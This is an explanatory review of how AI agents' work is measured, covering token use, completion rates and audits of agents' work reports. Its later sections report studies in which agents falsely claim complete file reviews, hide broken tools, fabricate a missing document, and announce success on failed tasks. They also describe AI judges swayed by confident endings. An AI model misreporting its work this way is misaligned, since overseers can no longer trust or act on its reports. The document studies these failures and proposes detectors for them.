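Some of agents' trading may be close to random. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models that trade directly often buy something just after selling it, or the reverse, even when their instructions set a minimum holding period. The same model makes different trades on identical data, even when developers turn off the randomness in how it picks words. The researchers think this happens partly because a model has no built-in memory of its recent trades and doesn't account for fees, which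 can lead it to trade too much or not at all. They recommend having the model write a strategy as code for an ordinary program to carry out.

### Long runs on coding tasks

A coding agent does not pay a fee for each mistaken step as a trader does, so extra activity is less obviously harmful. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models attempt 500 real programming problems four times each, then ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. The second-cheapest run was somewhat more likely to succeed than the cheapest, but the success rate then leveled off. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In expensive runs, agents returned more often to files they had already read or edited.

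It matters that this comparison stays within a single problem, because harder problems take longer. An invented example shows how misleading it can be to mix easy and hard tasks:

| | Successful short runs | Successful long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long runs succeed more often on both kinds of task, but their overall success rate is much lower because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. A manager who saw only the bottom row might limit run length and make the agent worse.

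Bai and colleagues' method avoids that mistake but leaves a different problem. An agent that goes wrong early will use more tokens trying to recover, so the extra tokens may be a result of the trouble rather than the cause of the failure. Some of them may also have rescued runs that would otherwise have failed.

All eight models solved the same 230 problems and failed the same 100. They generally used more tokens per problem on those 100. The difference was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models do not reliably detect when they cannot solve a problem, so they keep working. An unusually long run could therefore be a reason for an overseer to check the result more closely.

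Token use was also an unreliable way to choose between models. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but Kimi-K2 used the most and was the least accurate, while GPT-5 did well with over 1.5 million fewer tokens per problem. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens.

Token use also depends on details unrelated to the quality of the work. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that agents can use far more tokens when they write in a less common programming language, partly because they struggle with its grammar. Although the agents could see all the tests and run them at any time, some kept revising a solution after it had passed every test, and others spent turns on unrelated work instead of checking whether their solution passed.

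### When more computation helps

There is a good argument that an agent should do more work, at least when something can check the results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Making ten attempts instead of one raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 89% if a reliable test can identify a successful attempt. Without a test, the agent has to pick an attempt at random, and its success rate stays at 20%.

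A flawed test gives a result in between. Suppose it passes every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in ten, and the agent submits the first one that passes. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so the submitted answer is correct 71% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure, because the remaining errors come from the test.

This may be why more computation has such different effects in different settings. In coding, an agent can learn from tests that its last attempt failed. However much research the trading agents did, nothing available to them before a trade distinguished good picks from bad ones. The minimum wage estimate is closer to the trading case because it is also hard to check.

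### Tokens and code at one company

Benchmark problems are short and self-contained, so results on them may not hold for a whole week of work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared how many tokens each engineer's coding agents used with the engineer's *commits* (saved sets of code changes).

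In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits, and in weeks when they used ten times as many, they made about 35% more. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times token use at the 10th percentile.

Much of this variation reflects how people work with agents. Some engineers used far more tokens than others week after week, whatever they produced. Most of the tokens were text the agent had already processed, which the software resent at every turn. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received, so a long conversation can use many tokens without producing much. When engineers switched to a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

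Commit counts also measure activity rather than code quality, so the study mostly compares one kind of volume with another. They also miss work that never becomes code. In a survey at the company, technical staff had used their coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of cases, most often to analyze data or brainstorm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of the tokens did not vary with commits. Some of those tokens may have contributed to useful research and others to nothing, but a token count doesn't show which.

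Dividing tokens by commits, as some companies do to measure efficiency, does not solve the problem, because an engineer can look more efficient just by having a busy week. In a week with twice the usual number of commits, engineers used only about 20% more tokens, so tokens per commit fell by about 40%.

Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the study cannot show what would happen if a company told them to use more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues (2026), in which a company ordered its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The number doubled, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold.

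### How fast developers think they are

Because token counts are so uninformative, a company could instead ask its engineers whether agents help. At JetBrains, technical staff reported in 91% of cases that a coding agent had saved them time that week, with a median saving of 10 hours, although people can be wrong about their own speed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a 2025 trial of how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether they could use the tools. They took 19% longer with them, as Agarwal and colleagues also note. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

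The tools have improved since then. In early 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed to a speedup, but said its estimates were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The original slowdown is a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between programmers' actual and perceived speed is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

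Watching a tool produce code quickly may feel like progress, which would explain part of that gap. METR's trial did not vary how much activity the programmers saw, so it cannot confirm this.

### Ranking staff by token use

Some companies treated token use as a sign of good work. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that a leaderboard of Meta's 250 heaviest users recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after The Information wrote about it, because people had shared its data outside the company.

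A longtime Meta engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* that the ranking's real aim was probably to get people to use more AI. It could well do that, and a company may have good reasons to want its staff to try a new tool.

Senior executives have also treated heavy use as a sign of a good engineer. Munis quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company's best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". That gain is far larger than the JetBrains figures would suggest, but it describes one exceptional engineer, who may have been more productive than others before using agents.

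Amazon also had a ranking, and it told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Employees admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated to move up, and one did so after managers complained about too little AI use. Amazon closed the ranking and said it had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the cost.

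Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers in October 2026, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Amazon now asks engineers to judge AI by its results for customers, the business and the team, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026). It still considers token use and code activity useful signals, but warns that making them targets may add cost or complexity. It also wants employees to recognize when AI does not help, according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026). Meta has told its engineers that it will not use token counts to evaluate their impact, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

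These rankings are evidence that some managers valued visible AI use, but the managers were judging their staff, not the agents. They could have distrusted everything the agents wrote and still rewarded the employees who used agents most.

### Counting finished tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a measure closer to what a principal needs to know, an estimate of how often agents finish the company's researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

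Unlike a count of an agent's actions, a completion rate accounts for the tasks the agent failed to finish and shows where it is weak. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The agents may have been equally busy on both. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A manager could not tell from the size of such a bill which kind of task the money had gone to.

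The rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and they depend on how well the company can recognize success. If nobody notices a mistake and so nobody steps in, a failed task can look like one the agent completed by itself.

OpenAI still counts activity, and the same publication has sections on lines of code changed and research experiments under the heading "Outputs". Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent. But researchers also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

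## Audits of what agents say they did

When someone measures how often agents finish their tasks, the first evidence is usually the agents' own work reports. A report can mislead its reader with false statements, or it can contain only true statements but so many that the reader gets the wrong impression or stops reading. Comparing the report with the agent's trace is a good way to find false statements, but it is little help in judging whether a true report is too long to be useful.

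*Overclaiming* is reporting work or completion that the agent's own trace contradicts. An expense agent that checked ten of 40 receipts but reports checking all 40 has overclaimed, even if every amount is correct. If it instead describes its ten checks over three pages and says that 30 receipts remain, its report is tedious but honest.

### File reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers.

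| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a company's servers | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to describe the scope of its review. Each folder was small enough for all eight proprietary models in the test to hold every file in working memory.

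The researchers recorded all tool calls, including those of subagents. They counted a file as "touched" if the agent received at least one line that appeared in no other file, which is a lenient test. If a run left any file untouched, an AI judge compared the agent's final reply and brief with the list of untouched files. It then decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. When the researchers repeated these judgments eight times, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs.

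Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. That left 1,140 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |

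Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full.

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always described its coverage, but in 59% of its incomplete reviews it falsely claimed that the review was complete. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 66% it did not mention the gap. An auditor who checked only for false statements would rate Grok as much more honest than Opus.

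These rates come from five demanding tasks that the researchers adjusted, mostly by testing Claude Opus, until the tasks brought out the behavior, so they don't estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. The lenient test also misses some exaggeration. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs and got credit for a complete review, although it had received only 57% of the lines.

### Defects the agents missed

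The agents' false claims were harmful because some of the files they skipped were important. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time when they had not.

| Runs in which the agent | Defects missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
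| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. Some of that difference may come from task difficulty, because the figures combine easy and hard tasks.

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were checking the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. An honest report is therefore not evidence of a good review. But admitting a gap lets the reader do the missing work or send it back, which they would have no reason to do if they believed the review was complete.

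Even a complete trace would not reveal every false claim. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A trace would show that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the proof as written.

### The effect of requiring subagents

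Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times on the same tasks. They told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents in half of the runs and to use no subagents in the other half. The last row is calculated from their results for each model.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
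| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

An agent that used several subagents as readers found more of the defects. This is fairly strong evidence that more activity can improve results, because the researchers chose which agents used subagents and kept everything else in the task the same.

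Smyth and colleagues rightly stress that subagents did not make agents more honest about incomplete reviews. But it also matters to users that misleading reports became a third less common overall, because more reviews were complete. Admissions of incomplete reviews fell from 66 to 12. One possible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back and may not know what they skipped. In Opus 5 documentation that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

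### Disputed claims in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, some from the SWE-chat collection. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. This percentage is a share of the episodes, not of all sessions, and it leaves out false reports that nobody challenged.

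That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while disputes of all kinds became less frequent. However, when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line agents had a higher share of misreporting and made up more of the later sessions, which may explain part of the trend.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 339 claims from SWE-chat that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into eleven types, which fall into four groups. The groups' shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two groups.

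| Group | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as running when the old version still was |

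In one of the cases, a user's program kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables when the program started, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that, and found that the routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

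The agent had edited the files, so an overseer who compared its report with a list of edits would have found nothing wrong. In many of the cases, the agent made real edits and passed tests but made a false claim about what this work had achieved. The agent that reported "Done" had also passed 225 tests.

### How common unfaithful reports are, and what they cost

The disputed claims cannot show how common the problem is, because a claim was included only if a user noticed it and the agent admitted it. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the preceding conversation and tool records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

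"Unfaithful" here includes claims that went beyond the evidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often reports came with failed work. The records were not enough to settle some claims, so the true share in the sample could be higher. The sample comes from SWE-chat, and companies' private projects may differ.

Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raised the averages. The recorded time excludes time the user spent reading or thinking between messages. The task was often unfinished, so some of this work would have been necessary even after an honest report, and the figures therefore overstate the extra work caused by the false claim.

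Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Software that does not work annoys users however the agent describes it, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the agent's description.

### Reports on tasks that failed

Agents also misreport tasks that they could not have completed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file-reading tool. When that tool was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning the failure 62.5% of the time on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2.

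Some tasks asked for an analysis of a document that did not exist. In 45% of these, the agent wrote a fake document and saved it as if it had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues did not count files that contained any hint that they were made up. Some agents went on to read and analyze the file they had written. These steps make the run longer, and a reader who skims the trace could mistake them for ordinary work.

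The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents reported failures. When Guo and colleagues removed strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, from the tasks, the share of failures that three models left unreported fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still left 25–50% of failures unreported. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

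*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines *false success*, in which an agent says it has completed a task when the system it worked on shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has been processed, but the database has no record of it. Advani analyzed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, 1,730 of which ended in failure. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and was honest in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. False success therefore occurred in about 6% of all conversations.

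GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of the tasks it failed, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for shopping tasks, but only 3% for telephone service, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That could mean agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome. Advani does not conclude this, because telephone service is a single type of task and differs from the others in many ways.

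### AI judges and confident endings

Companies often use AI judges to monitor agents. Advani asked five AI judges to tell false successes from real ones. The best result was an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judges a full description of what the task required did not raise that score.

The judges seem to have relied on how the conversation ended. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs with a confident ending as 0.27 to 0.36 closer to completion than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani also had a language model rewrite the last message of honest failures to claim success. This changed the verdicts of both judges tested in 11 of 45 cases, although the agent's actions were the same.

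This weakness is separate from some AI judges' preference for longer answers, because a confident ending can be a single sentence. Advani also writes that in another benchmark, AppWorld, judges took longer sequences of actions as evidence of success. That would be a direct case of judges mistaking volume for competence, but Advani reports no separate measurement of the effect. At best, the judges did little better than chance on AppWorld, and that could have other causes.

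### Training that rewards apparent success

In the April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes overclaiming as part of a broader pattern called "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt thinks training has taught models to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well, and doubts that they are carrying out any deliberate plan.

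The post draws mostly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The agents tended to skip the harder parts and report that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said right away that they had not. This makes it less likely that they couldn't tell the work was incomplete, though the question may have prompted them to check.

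The suspected cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work it judges complete, 0.5 for an honest report of partial work, and 0 for a false claim that it catches. If it catches 20% of false claims, an agent that did half the work averages 0.8 points by claiming to have finished and gets 0.5 by reporting honestly. Training will therefore reinforce false claims. Honest reports score higher only if the grader catches more than half of the false claims.

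If its grader reads only the final report, an agent can look competent without taking any of the actions it reports, whereas the fund managers in the economic models had to make a trade to look informed.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Advani's results show that such graders are easy to find, since an AI judge that rates a confident failure above an honest one would reward confidence over honesty if a developer used it in training.

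Pressure in the prompt also affects how honestly agents report their work. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, found that in all three types of task, agents were deceptive more often when the prompt pushed them to report success than when it was neutral. One prompt warned that an honest report of unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty, and the agent overstated how much it had finished. These results show that models respond to such incentives, but not that training created the habit of misreporting.

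OpenAI tried to correct o3's behavior by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. GPT-5, which had been trained against deception, never hid the problem when Guo and colleagues asked it for a document that didn't exist, but it hid the failure 62.5% of the time when its reading tool was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The correction may have worked only for situations that resembled the training, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare these models with versions that did not receive that training.

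Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation. If the tasks in training were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, nothing would have taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Guo and colleagues point out that a failed tool often produces only a line of text, which a model may treat as a minor glitch. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with graders that differ only in whether they check the report against the trace.

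### What developers report about their own models

Developers also test for false claims and publish the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding work.

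Developers' own results can look much better than those of outside audits. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 was misleading in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%.

Both figures can be right because the tests differ. In Anthropic's test of code summaries, the model receives a finished record of a coding session with failures that a user would probably miss. The record contains all the evidence, and the model only has to summarize it. In OverclaimBench, the model has to identify which files it never opened, after doing a long task itself. A principal who reads only the 4.6% figure would expect far more reliable reports of long file reviews than the model delivers.

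General safety ratings are even less useful for this purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than that of previous Sonnet models. That rating covers much more than work reports, and Sonnet 5 was misleading in 83% of its incomplete reviews.

Greenblatt likewise found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less honest about their work than their system cards suggested. The post attributes this partly to Greenblatt's unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own tests, and gives commercial incentives as another possible reason.

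### Report length, activity and false claims

None of these audits compares the length of reports with their accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Advani, who counted agents' calls to other programs in AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, payments and shopping. The count covers failed runs of older models such as GPT-4o.

| | Average calls when the agent claimed success | Average calls when the agent admitted failure |
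|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 23 | 37 |
| Hardest tasks | 51 | 34 |

The agents that made false claims had done less than the honest ones on easy tasks but more on hard tasks, so an overseer could not use one activity cutoff for both. In OverclaimBench, too, agents that had read less than a tenth of the lines claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them.

A longer report is more likely to contain a false claim, even if each claim is just as reliable. If 5% of claims are unfaithful and errors are independent, a report with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim, and a report with 20 claims has a 64% chance. An agent could lower this risk by writing less, but it might leave out something the reader needs. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage omissions.

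A false report can be as short as the one-word claim "Done", but true details can also make an incomplete job look thorough. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and 85 of the files had never reached the model. Greenblatt describes reports that list everything the agent did at length, sometimes with check marks. These lists give the reader little information but strongly imply that the task is finished.

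Opus 5 also filled one of its reports on the proofs with numbers, but it used them to show how many proofs it had read in each folder, 74 of 240 in all. It called the 113 unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It missed one of the three planted defects, but its reader knew which proofs still needed checking.

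## Ways to summarize agent work honestly

An honest work report must state the outcome, which part of the task that outcome covers, and what still needs doing. An agent's trace usually contains most of this information, but the overseer rarely has time to find it. Researchers have proposed several ways to include it in the report, and have mostly tested whether the reports are accurate, less often whether they help people make better decisions.

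### The same review, reported twice

In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to check 40 files for security problems before a release on Friday. The agent reports:

> Security review complete. 212 tool calls, 40 files reviewed, 31 findings.

According to the trace, the agent opened only 27 of the files. It wrote tests that reproduced three of the problems, and based the other 28 findings on reading the code. A more useful report on the same work would be:

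> The code is not ready for release. Tests reproduce three security problems: customers can see each other's orders, a discount code works more than once, and the search page runs code that a visitor types into it. Another 28 possible problems are unconfirmed (list attached). I opened 27 of the 40 files. The 13 I did not open cover refunds (request, approve, partial, reverse, limits, history), gift cards (issue, redeem, balance, expire) and staff accounts (create, permissions, delete).

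The new version leads to different decisions:

| Decision | After the original report | After the rewritten report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the shop release on Friday? | Yes, once engineers have dealt with the 31 findings | Not until someone has also reviewed the 13 unopened files |
| What should engineers do first? | Start at the top of the list | Fix the three reproduced problems |
| What should the agent do next? | Nothing | Open the 13 files and test the other 28 findings |
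| Is it better than an agent that reported nine findings, all confirmed? | Apparently, with over three times as many | Not clearly, with three confirmed |

If each finding takes an engineer half an hour to investigate, the full list takes 15.5 hours, so their order matters. The summary leaves out the number of tool calls because none of these decisions depends on it.

The file count should come from the trace rather than the agent's memory. Even an accurate count doesn't show how much of each file the agent read. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' test of file reviews, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file had read less than half of the lines.

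### Stating what the work covered

Some agents already state the limits of their work. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive searches through large document collections, examined the final messages from 300 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its search might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs, while two GPT-6 models running in Codex did so in only 16 of 200. In one of those 16, the agent disclosed that it had individually reviewed "only 6,150 of 145,478 records". These counts include every run, whether or not the search had missed anything, so they don't show how often agents mislead readers.

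A warning that appears in every report soon becomes useless. "Coverage may be incomplete" applies to an agent that skipped one file and to one that skipped 30. If the report gives the number of skipped files or lists them, the reader can decide what to do about them.

Yang and colleagues recommend that any claim of success identify the version of the work it applies to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. An honest report would have given the test result and said that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

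They have not tested how such reports affect readers, but they propose a way to score reports without rewarding omissions. They would compare an overstated, a faithful and an overly cautious report about the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting.

### Linking claims to evidence

A *claim-to-evidence ledger* connects each statement in a report to the actions, files or checks that support it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds one while an agent works. An ordinary program first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and phases, and adds links with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back to a table, a test result or a changed file.

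In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to a code library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library's other functions handle missing points, corrected its own function and added a test for that case. Its final status mentioned one passing run, but the ledger showed which test covered which behavior.

Kim and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors. The links are a language model's interpretation and can be incomplete or wrong. A false "supports" link might make a bad claim look well founded, so the interface keeps the original records one click away.

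A ledger can also go unread. If each of the shop's 31 findings had three links, the reviewer would have 93 links to check. Kim and colleagues suggest showing only the part of the ledger around one claim and highlighting claims that lack support. For the shop, the highlighting would draw attention to the 28 findings without a test.

### Tracking each requirement

A ledger can also track the requirements of a task. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions. For each condition, their ledger records whether the search results support it, contradict it or leave it open, and separately whether the agent believes the answer meets it.

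In their example, an agent looking for a musician settles on Drake. It has evidence for one condition, assumes a second, overlooks a search result that contradicts a third, and never considers a fourth. They call an answer *underverified* if at least one condition lacks support. Such an answer can still be correct. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent they tested, got about 57% of the 215 questions right, but a third of those correct answers were underverified.

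Agents then saw the evidence half of the ledger during the search. The table includes an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, with and without the ledger, and a version that had to keep searching longer.

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 43.8 |
| With extra searching | 41.3% | 52.9% | 70.5 |
| With the ledger | 50.7% | 49.8% | 41.6 |
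| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 48.1 |
| With the ledger | 58.9% | 51.4% | 16.9 |

Extra searching made the gpt-oss agent's runs 61% longer and raised its accuracy by two points. The ledger raised its accuracy by almost 12 points with slightly fewer turns. Tongyi improved only a little, but it needed about a third as many turns, so most of its earlier activity seems to have been unnecessary.

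The figures for underverified answers may make the gpt-oss agent look better than it is, because the same model kept its ledger and judged the result. A different model graded accuracy, so the accuracy gain is more reliable. People who checked a sample of the underverified verdicts agreed with 93% of them.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a related method, Certify, that links each piece of evidence to a requirement. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent should answer and which open requirement it should research next. On three sets of questions, Certify made this decision more accurately than ordinary search agents and AI judges in their default settings.

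These ledgers helped the agents, but they may not help people in the same way. The redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised users' confidence but barely improved their accuracy. A check mark that appears only when a source supports the requirement might be safer than one that repeats the agent's own trace, but it would need to be tested with people.

### FaithDetector

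Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check finished reports. It reads the whole report along with the earlier conversation and tool records, then compares each checkable claim with those records. For each claim, it gives a verdict, the evidence and a reason. Its instructions cover the kinds of false claim that the researchers had found in disputed reports, such as crediting a test to the wrong version.

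The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 randomly sampled reports, using their own annotations as the correct answers. The baseline was the same model with the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
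| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct (421 of 463, or 90.9%), and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims caught (421 of 484, or 87.0%). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 88.9%.

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

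In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector identified the mismatch, but the baseline did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim, that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, even though the command normally creates it.

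With about one alarm per report, an overseer could realistically check them all. But FaithDetector judges the claims in a report, so it can miss a report that misleads by leaving something out. It should catch "40 files reviewed" in the shop example, but if the agent had reported only its findings, there would have been no false claim to flag.

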